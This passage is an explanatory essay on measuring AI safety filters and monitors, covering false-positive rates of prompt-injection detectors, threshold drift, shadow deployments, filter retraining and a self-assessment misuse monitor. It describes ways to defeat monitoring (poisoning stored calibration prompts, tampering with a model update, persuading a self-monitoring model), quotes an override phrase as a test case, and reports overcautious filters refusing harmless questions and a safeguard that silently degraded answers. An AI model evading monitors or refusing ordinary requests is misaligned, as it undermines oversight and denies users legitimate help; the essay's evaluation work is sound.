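The DeBERTa detector has the best F1 and flags only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test set, but it flags 31.4% of the harmless security-related requests from public collections. Most users rarely ask about security, so 31.4% is not an estimate of its false-positive rate in service, though it could be fairly close for a company whose customers are security engineers.

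Wrong labels cannot explain these rates. One of the researchers checked 200 of the 1,472 requests and found 3 that were not clearly harmless. A second person, who had not seen the first labels, agreed on 199 of the 200. Both worked on the project, so an outside check would be better, but even if a few per cent of the labels were wrong, they would account for only a small part of a 31.4% rate.

Raising the threshold helps only to a limited extent. Shire and Kim trained three detectors, repeated the training five times, and tried every threshold. In no run did any threshold give both an F1 of at least 95 on the main test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the requests from public collections. The lowest false-positive rate that DeBERTa reached with an F1 of 95 averaged 22.6%. In one run, about a third of the security-related requests scored above 0.9, so they were not borderline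 cases.

The F1 requirement of 95 is somewhat arbitrary, because attacks make up 53% of the main test set and F1 on that set depends heavily on catching them. DistilBERT could meet the 10% limit on all 1,472 requests, but it would then catch only 78.9% of attacks. A developer might well accept that in a service where attacks are rare.

Shire and Kim also tried to correct the scores with temperature scaling, which divides each logit z by a constant T before converting it to a probability. This made the probabilities more accurate on ordinary data but did not change the false-positive rate, because σ(z/T) is above 0.5 exactly when z is above 0, for any positive T. Scaling also keeps the inputs in the same order, so any result that could be reached by changing the threshold after scaling could already be reached without scaling.

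### Specialist fields, formats and disguises

*PIDS-Bench* has a separate set for medicine, law, finance and computer code, with 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks per field. DistilBERT flagged 25.4% of the harmless legal texts but no more than 2.9% in any other field. For the word-frequency model, the figures were 25.2% and at most 1.2%. DistilBERT also caught only 43.5% of the attacks in code. An average over the four fields would hide both failures.

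DistilBERT's legal result also had a standard deviation of 20 points across its five training runs, so a developer who trained it only once could easily have missed the problem. The harmless legal texts come from European Court of Human Rights cases, which makes them a reasonable test for a service where lawyers upload documents, but less so for one where members of the public ask about their tenancy.

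To test the effect of format, *PIDS-Bench* rewrites 333 of the harmless security-related requests in three ways each. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% when the request was inside JSON, 79.6% when other text surrounded it, and 91.8% when it followed an opening that resembled a system prompt. DeBERTa-PI flagged every rewritten request. These rates reflect both the format and the security-related content, because DeBERTa flagged 38.3% of the full set of security-related requests without any rewriting. A developer could separate the two causes by putting ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or holiday plans, into the same formats.

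The imitation system prompt also makes the labels less certain, because a harmless request placed after it could become a real attempt to give the model new instructions. Nobody independently checked whether the rewritten requests were still harmless.

A fourth set contains 405 attacks with disguised spelling. DeBERTa caught 98.7% of them, but its training data includes the same kinds of disguise, so this tests only familiar methods. The set contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure the false-positive rate. A developer who adds canonicalisation or trains on disguised attacks also needs harmless text with odd spelling, such as gamers' usernames, product codes and messages in several alphabets.

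### Training on harmless examples

The usual remedy for these false positives is to add similar harmless examples to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 security-related examples they had written, kept them separate from all the test prompts, and retrained both neural detectors.

| Share of harmless requests flagged | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
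| Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| All 1,472 | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

Nearly all of the gain is on requests written in the same style as the new training examples, so the halving of false positives in the last row overstates how much the remedy helps with other requests. DeBERTa barely changed on the requests from public collections, and DistilBERT's improvement there could be due to chance in training. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 made no clear difference on those requests.

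This is overfitting again, but to harmless prompts instead of attacks. The obvious next experiment is to train on harmless requests from real conversations. Shire and Kim did not try this, so the result does not show that training on harmless requests fails in general.

Their breakdown of the remaining errors suggests what those examples should contain. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public requests that used phrases like "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the others. It also flagged 37.0% of the requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly, which people wrote to train models. The detector's training data included paraphrases of other Dolly prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

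### Thresholds that don't carry over

Dolly is also a poor choice for setting thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts, then measured the rate on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts. The table shows the results for a probe and for MTK, the detector that compares prompts with a reference bank. The last two columns show the probe's average catch rate over twelve attack families, first with the Dolly threshold and then with one set on separate ToxicChat prompts.

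| Underlying model | MTK: harmless flagged | Probe: harmless flagged | Probe: attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Probe: attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The false-positive rates are two to five times what the developer intended. On WildChat, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model also exceeded 5%. With only 200 prompts, chance could push the true rate up to about 9%, but most results were higher. Setting MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave lower rates, so the kind of prompt mattered more than how many there were.

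This is partly because MTK and the probe both use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which probably makes Dolly prompts score unusually low. But two detectors that don't use Dolly in this way had the same problem on all four models. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat, and vice versa, though not perfectly.

The last two columns of the table show how this affects claims of improvement. A developer who used the Dolly threshold would report that the probe on Vicuna catches 76.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. At a threshold that gives about 5% false positives on real users' prompts, the probe catches 40.3%.

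Md Anas Biswas's *Confidently Wrong* reports a similar test of four prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a collection of harmless prompts, then left it unchanged. The table shows the share of harmless inputs that each detector flagged.

| Harmless inputs | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M | Qwen2.5 7B as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
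| Harmless part of a jailbreak collection | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Emails and tables from BIPIA | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

No detector keeps its false-positive rate to 1% on all three new sets, and the ranking depends on the set. ProtectAI flags the fewest prompts in the second row and the most in the third. The thresholds here are very low, between 0.004 and 0.028 for the first three detectors, because those detectors give most harmless prompts a score near zero. At the usual threshold of 0.5, they would flag fewer harmless prompts but catch fewer attacks.

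The third row also changes how to interpret ProtectAI's catch rate. ProtectAI flagged 39.7% of the clean emails and tables, but only 30.7% of them after Biswas inserted instructions to change how a model behaves, so the catch rate does not show even modest protection. A new threshold would not fix this, because ProtectAI tends to rank the clean documents as more suspicious than the attacks.

The Qwen judge caught even fewer of these attacks, 19.5%, but that is easier to fix. Its AUROC on the same documents was 0.909, and it flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones, so a developer could lower its threshold for documents to catch more attacks and still stay within the original 1% limit on false positives.

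### Scores that look like probabilities

A detector's score usually runs from 0 to 1, but it can be a poor estimate of the probability of an attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, the larger Prompt Guard gave attacks an average score of about 0.09 on documents containing scams or misinformation. It still caught 78% of them because its threshold was only 0.004. But a system that sent only inputs with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to a human reviewer would probably have missed most of these attacks.

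The standard measure of whether scores match probabilities did not reveal the problem. Expected calibration error sorts the inputs into groups with similar scores, then compares each group's average score with the share of attacks in it:

calibration error = Σ (inputs in group / all inputs) × |average score − share of attacks|

Prompt Guard's error on these documents was 0.062, where 0 is perfect. Because only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, a useless detector that gave every document a score of 0 would do almost as well, with an error of 60/838, or 0.072. On the attacks alone, Biswas calculated that Prompt Guard's error was 0.907. A developer who wants to use scores as probabilities should therefore report calibration separately for attacks and harmless requests.

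Biswas's main measure is less convincing than the low average scores. It is the average of 1 − p over the attacks a detector misses, where p is the score, and it was between 0.99 and 1 for every detector and type of attack. Biswas concludes that these detectors miss attacks with near-certainty. But a missed attack is by definition one that scores below the threshold t, so the measure must be greater than 1 − t. With Prompt Guard's threshold of 0.004, it had to be above 0.996. The result therefore mostly reflects the low thresholds.

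### Strict false-positive limits

MTK caught only 0.2% of suffix attacks on Llama 3 with a threshold set for 5% false positives, but its AUROC of 0.918 for these attacks doesn't show this failure. Both figures are possible because an AUROC of 0.918 means that, on average, 8.2% of harmless prompts score higher than an attack. If every attack scored just below the top 8.2% of harmless prompts, a threshold that flags only the top 5% would miss them all.

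The problem gets worse as the false-positive limit becomes stricter. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, no detector that reads a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 74.2% of attacks at 5% false positives and 17.4% at 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting each family's catch rate at 1% false positives. This is a better guide than AUROC, but a 1% limit is still lenient for a large service.

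### Running the check

The developer of an existing service should set the threshold using a random sample of the service's own traffic, which has the right formats and mix of subjects. The developer of a new service has to use the closest public collection of requests, then set the threshold again once the service has real users. If the filter will read both chat messages and uploaded documents, each probably needs its own threshold.

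The developer then measures the false-positive rate on a separate sample. All of one user's requests should go in the same sample, because people often repeat themselves. The samples must also be large. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), some models flagged none of 125 harmless prompts, but their true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.9%.

The next step is to break the results down by field and group of users, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of harmless requests overall, but 3% of those from a group that sends 2% of the traffic. That group accounts for 0.06 of the 0.1 percentage points, so the rate for everyone else is about 0.04%. The group's harmless requests are therefore flagged more than 70 times as often as other people's.

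Such differences have plausible causes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites earlier research in which classifiers learned to associate the names of religious, ethnic and other groups with harm, because of how those names appeared in the training data. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on prompts rewritten in different dialects of English. To check that the filters were not simply reacting to unusual text, the study also added a comparable amount of random typing errors and calculated

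dialect effect = change caused by the dialect − change caused by the errors

The errors made almost no difference. Some dialects changed the filters' results substantially but another had almost no effect, so a developer cannot test one dialect and assume that the rest will behave the same way. If a group is too small to appear often in a random sample, the developer should collect extra requests from it and report their results separately.

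Finally, a reviewer should read every request that either the old or the new filter flagged, without knowing which one flagged it, and correct the labels before the false-positive rates are calculated. If one in a thousand requests in a "harmless" sample is really an attack, a perfect filter will appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an old filter that misses those attacks will look better than a new one that catches them. With 100,000 requests and two filters that each flag 0.1%, the reviewer would read at most 200.

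Reading the false positives also shows why the filter made its mistakes. The word-frequency model in *PIDS-Bench* gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "internal" raise its score whether the user is giving an instruction or asking about one. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found two patterns in models trained to resist injections. One defence refused about 70% of harmless texts with trigger words, including software documentation on how to "ignore" differences in spacing. Another refused few of the general texts but 45% to 65% of those about security. The test had only 61 examples, but the two patterns call for different training data. The overall refusal rates would not have shown which data to collect.

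## Filters observed in service and across updates

A developer with a running service can test a new filter on real user requests, usually in two stages. In a shadow deployment, the new filter classifies live requests and logs the results, but only the old filter blocks requests. In a staged release, the new filter starts blocking for a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and the developer raises that share if nothing goes wrong.

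In a shadow deployment, the old and new filters run on the same exchanges, but only the old one blocks responses. The developer can count and read the cases where they disagree, and no user loses an answer if the new filter turns out to be bad. But the test doesn't show how people respond to being blocked by the new filter. Many will rephrase the request, and an attacker may send twenty variations, so the refusal rate can rise once the filter is in force. Also, when the old filter stops a response, the new one can only classify the text before the stop.

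A staged release removes both limitations for the users in it, and it tests both the classifier and the software that stops a response. It works best if the developer randomly assigns each user, rather than each request, to a version. If requests were assigned separately, an attacker could resend a blocked one until it reached the weaker filter.

### What live traffic can measure

Live traffic is large enough to measure refusal rates precisely. Distinguishing a rate of 0.036% from one of 0.050% takes about 340,000 exchanges per version, by the earlier formula for comparing two low rates. A service with a million exchanges a day reaches that number within a day, although it needs somewhat more because one person's requests tend to be alike.

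A refusal rate says much less about attacks, because they are such a small part of the traffic. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 attacks:

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 420 | 0.051% |
| B | 10 | 500 | 0.051% |

Filter A is better on both measures, but the two filters have the same refusal rate. A reviewer who read all 510 flagged exchanges from each filter would see the difference, but would still not know how many attacks both filters had missed, because nobody reads the exchanges that neither filter flags. Randomly sampling unflagged exchanges hardly helps, because Filter B misses 90 attacks and a sample of 10,000 would contain about one of them.

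It takes less work to send known attacks through the live service and count how many the filter stops. This also reveals traffic that the filter never reads, which a count of flags cannot do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. According to the Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the biological-weapons filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, which picked out 1,197 suspicious transcripts, and found no clearly malicious use. A chart of flags would have shown nothing unusual during those eleven months, but one test attack a day on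 each platform would probably have exposed the fault immediately.

### Choosing the baseline

Anthropic ran the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, the cascade that starts with a probe, in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the system Anthropic published in 2025, which makes the reduction look large, but their results also include three more recent baselines.

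| System | Production traffic refused | Final system's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| System published in 2025 | 0.38% | 87% lower |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers, as built for the newer study | 0.073% | 32% lower |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 32% higher |
| First cascade | 0.036% | 39% higher |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | 0.050% | |

Most of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% therefore came before any of the study's changes. The newer implementation of the old design refused about a fifth as much traffic as the published one. Exchange classification then roughly halved the rate, and the last step raised it by about 140 refusals per million exchanges.

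Refusals rose rather than fell, though that may well be a good trade for an eightfold saving in compute. The probe could explain the increase, since it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did. Changes in traffic could also explain it, because the systems guarded different models and the paper's main text gives dates only for the last measurement. The final system might even have caught more real attacks, but to account for the whole rise it would have to catch an extra 140 in every million exchanges. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges to determine the cause.

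The table also shows that filters matched on public data can refuse at different rates in production. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the separate classifiers and of the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one system refused almost twice as much as the other. The cleanest baseline would be the old system, run in shadow mode alongside the new one for the same month.

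### A filter that helps to train its successor

Live traffic can also supply the failures that a developer trains the next version on. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system called SESG, which the Chinese company Sangfor has used since April 2026 as its main way of updating its filter. The filter is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each round of updating has six steps:

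1. Sangfor's security staff look for a failure. They learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, red teaming, research papers and online forums, and of new kinds of harm mainly from customers. A program also searches the traffic for conversations unlike the training data.
2. A person confirms the failure, and the staff write a description of it with at least 30 examples.
3. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they apply the same disguise to harmful and harmless requests, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples are about the same subject. If the harm is helping people gamble, for instance, some of them discourage gambling.
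4. A second program checks each example's format and label, and checks that the whole batch covers what it should.
5. The deployed filter classifies the examples, and the program changes the mix to concentrate on the kind it gets wrong. If the filter blocks nearly everything that mentions the new subject, for example, it needs more practice on the harmless side.
6. Training starts from the deployed filter's weights. A third program examines the result and decides whether it needs more data or another stage of training before release.

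The search in the first step converts each conversation into an embedding and finds the ten training examples closest to it. The conversation's novelty score is its average distance from them:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest training examples

The program keeps conversations whose novelty scores are above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. Roughly 1% of traffic that resembles the training data will exceed that limit, or 10,000 conversations in a million. The program therefore groups similar conversations and shows a group to a person only if it has at least 30 members. An attack that closely resembles the training data but gets past the filter will have a low novelty score, so this search won't find it.

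Over six rounds, the filter learned to handle three new jailbreak techniques and three new kinds of harm. Ming and colleagues report that an update took 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over, whereas the manual process had handled three or four a month. These figures are good evidence that the loop is faster than the manual process.

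The evidence that it produces a better filter is harder to judge. On the six new threats, the final version outperformed one other adaptive method and fixed filters with up to nine billion parameters. But Ming and colleagues built the nine test sets for the same six threats that SESG had trained on. Even if every test prompt is new, a good score therefore doesn't show that six rounds of this training prepare the filter for a seventh threat.

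The loop makes it easy to run a better test. The developer can save every version of the filter and test each one on the threats that appeared after it. If the fifth version handles the sixth threat better than the first version does, and neither has trained on that threat, the filter is learning something general.

Ming and colleagues also report that the filter kept its general screening ability, which is reassuring, but the total can stay level while the filter gets worse on some attacks. After six rounds, evaluators should count losses against the first version as well as the previous one. If each round permanently lost a different 1% of the original attacks, each update would look almost harmless, but the filter would have lost 6% by the end.

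Using the deployed filter to choose its successor's data improves the new filter, which got worse in an ablation that reversed the rebalancing. But this method may also favour mislabelled examples, because they look just like mistakes by the filter. Suppose 2% of 4,000 examples have wrong labels, and the filter judges 90% of examples correctly, whether or not their labels are right. It will disagree with the label on 392 correctly labelled examples and 72 mislabelled ones. Wrong labels then make up about 16% of the disagreements, eight times their share of the batch. On a threat so new that the filter is right only half the time, the share would stay at 2%. The risk therefore grows as the filter improves, so the label checks in the fourth step matter most in later rounds.

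### When the model beneath the filter changes

A probe's behaviour can also change without anyone modifying the probe, because its input comes from the model it guards. Shire and Kim studied this across 16 updates of public language models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose to about 15% while AUROC barely changed.

An update can make a filter flag many more harmless prompts without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and the developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that the filter flags 1% of them. An update then raises every score by one standard deviation. The ranking of prompts doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. But the threshold is now 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and the filter flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. A shift of only about 1.3 standard deviations would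 raise the rate to 15%.

Shire and Kim say a probe fails closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open if the rate falls by at least half. They examined 18 cases in two groups of nine, and chose the model updates for the second group by a rule fixed in advance.

| Outcome at a 1% target | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Failed closed | 8 | 2 |
| Failed open | 0 | 1 |
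| Stayed within a factor of two | 1 | 6 |

The table shows that a developer can't assume a threshold will still work after an update. The groups differ both in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompts, so they can't be compared to find out which kind of update is safer.

If a probe fails closed, users will complain and the live refusal rate will jump. Failing open is harder to notice because the refusal rate falls and fewer people complain. A developer who watched only those two signals might mistake the failure for an improvement.

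Shire and Kim tested several automatic checks on the first group of updates, using probes on many different layers. A check based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of the failures. Another check runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and uses the mean and standard deviation of their new scores to estimate how many now exceed the old threshold. It detected 91.8% of the failures and correctly passed 89.8% of the cases without one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects any difference between two distributions of scores, found even more failures but passed only 54.3% of the cases without one, because scores can change a lot without moving many harmless prompts across the threshold.

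The repair is to set the threshold again on harmless prompts. In the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to 0.96–1.02 times its target. Shire and Kim also cite a concurrent anonymous study in which such a repair worked only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% false-positive target, ten may score above the threshold. If someone has added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those become the ten allowed above the threshold, which rises to their level. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the filter then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, while its false-positive rate would have looked excellent.

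An attacker who controlled the model update could reduce detection of one category of harm without the change showing up in the AUROC check or the estimate from harmless scores. This worked for one of the three targeted categories, in three of five attempts. Shire and Kim later added a check that used labelled harmful prompts from all three categories, and it detected every successful attempt. After each model update, a developer should therefore measure the catch rate for each attack family as well as reset the threshold.

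### False positives after the launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Anthropic said the filters were tuned cautiously and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

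The 5% figure is not a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because Fable 5's filters cover more subjects and a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges, each flagged independently, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per exchange.

Other measurements of how often the filter triggered varied with the prompts used. Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of the tasks in an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The anonymous site seconds0 tried 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. It blocked every question in high-school biology but only 73% of those in virology. Although the sample is small and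 the overall rate depends on the choice of subjects, this difference clearly shows that the filter was not ranking questions by danger. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter in launch week, though the model later answered it normally.

Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so blocking a harmless question about cells was correct under the filter's policy, though by any ordinary standard it was a false positive. For cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, low-risk uses of that kind, and benign uses. The filter is meant to block the first two. It also blocks a large fraction of the third as a "safety margin", because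 a request that looks slightly risky may be worse than it looks. Anthropic describes blocks in the fourth category, such as help with debugging, as likely false positives. A published false-positive rate for such a filter would mean little without an explanation of how the third category was counted.

Another safeguard lowered the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, and at first Anthropic did not tell users when this happened. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). After strong criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visibility matters for measurement as well as for trust. A user who gets a poor answer without explanation has no reason to report a false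 positive, so complaints about a hidden filter will be rare even if false positives are common.

Anthropic then made one filter stricter and another looser. The first change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended on 30 June, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

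The 99% figure comes from a test on a known attack, and since false positives also rose, lowering the threshold might have had some of the same effect. Anthropic also argues that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, Anthropic accepted more false positives from the new classifier mostly to enforce the safety margin.

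The second change, by contrast, made the filter less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had revised the filter's written rules to describe the harmless uses it allows in more detail, produced new training data from them, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 should now usually answer everyday questions about health and biology, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

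An 85% fall is a large gain for users, and because the filter blocked so many obviously harmless questions at launch, most of the fall probably came from removing false positives. But raising the filter's threshold could produce the same fall. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no catch rate for either version. The policy also changed, so some requests that the old filter correctly blocked are now allowed. To separate the effect of a better classifier from that of a narrower policy, Anthropic could relabel one set of requests under the new policy, run both versions on it, and report false positives and false negatives for each.

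Anthropic has also required 30-day retention of all traffic to models of this class, partly to identify false positives and new attacks. That makes this kind of comparison easier, because the company can run a later filter on the same month of requests.

### Checking a monitor against another classifier

Anthropic has since added a monitor that looks for misuse the filters miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why it reached this view. The user doesn't see the assessment. Because Claude has already processed the conversation, the assessment takes little extra compute. An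 article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, puts it at under 2% of compute.

The monitor has run since June 2026. Business Today reports that it only flags conversations for later review, without blocking any. It is therefore close to a permanent shadow deployment, except that people act on what it flags.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model prompted with what to look for. Self-assessment is cheaper to run and can catch much of what the stronger classifier flags. The percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not the share of harmful conversations caught, because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes.

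Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 600 of them along with 100 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 546 of those 700, or 78%. Between 446 and 546 of these are harmful, depending on how many of the 100 harmless conversations it flagged. It may also have caught any number of the 400 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Its true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 44.6% to 94.6% with the same 78% agreement.

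The 1% figure has the same problem. If Anthropic counted false positives against the stronger classifier, then a harmful conversation that only self-assessment noticed would count as a mistake. Such cases exist, since Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. According to Prothom Alo, self-assessment detected more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse linked to one customer in August, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. Agreement with a reference can't show that a monitor is better than the reference. This limitation becomes more important if self-assessment improves with each model, as Zhang and colleagues expect.

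Shared mistakes are the more serious concern. Two language models may miss the same disguised request, in which case neither the 78% nor the 1% changes. Self-assessment is particularly vulnerable to this because the model that judges the conversation also took part in it. An attacker who has persuaded Claude that a request is legitimate may have persuaded the monitor too. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor can miss misuse, especially when users try to evade it.

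One result depends less on the stronger classifier. Prothom Alo reports that researchers left examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the monitor's training data, and that the monitor still detected 90% of those threats. This is a test on held-out families, but it is easier for a large language model than for a small classifier, because the large model has already been trained on a great deal of text about fraud and hacking.

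Human review can give a rough estimate of how many harmful conversations both monitors miss. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 harmful conversations among those the first monitor flagged and 60 among those the second flagged, including 48 that both flagged. The first monitor caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80%. If the monitors' errors are independent, the first monitor also caught about 80% of all harmful conversations, so there were about 100 in total. The reviewers confirmed 92 different ones, so both monitors missed about eight. If the monitors tend to miss the same attacks, eight is an underestimate.

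Reviewers' time limits how much can be checked. A false-positive rate of 1% produces so many wrong flags that reviewers will mostly read flags with high priority scores. To learn how good the monitor is, and not just to find the worst cases, a developer also has to give reviewers a random sample of the low-priority flags and of the conversations that only the other classifier flagged.
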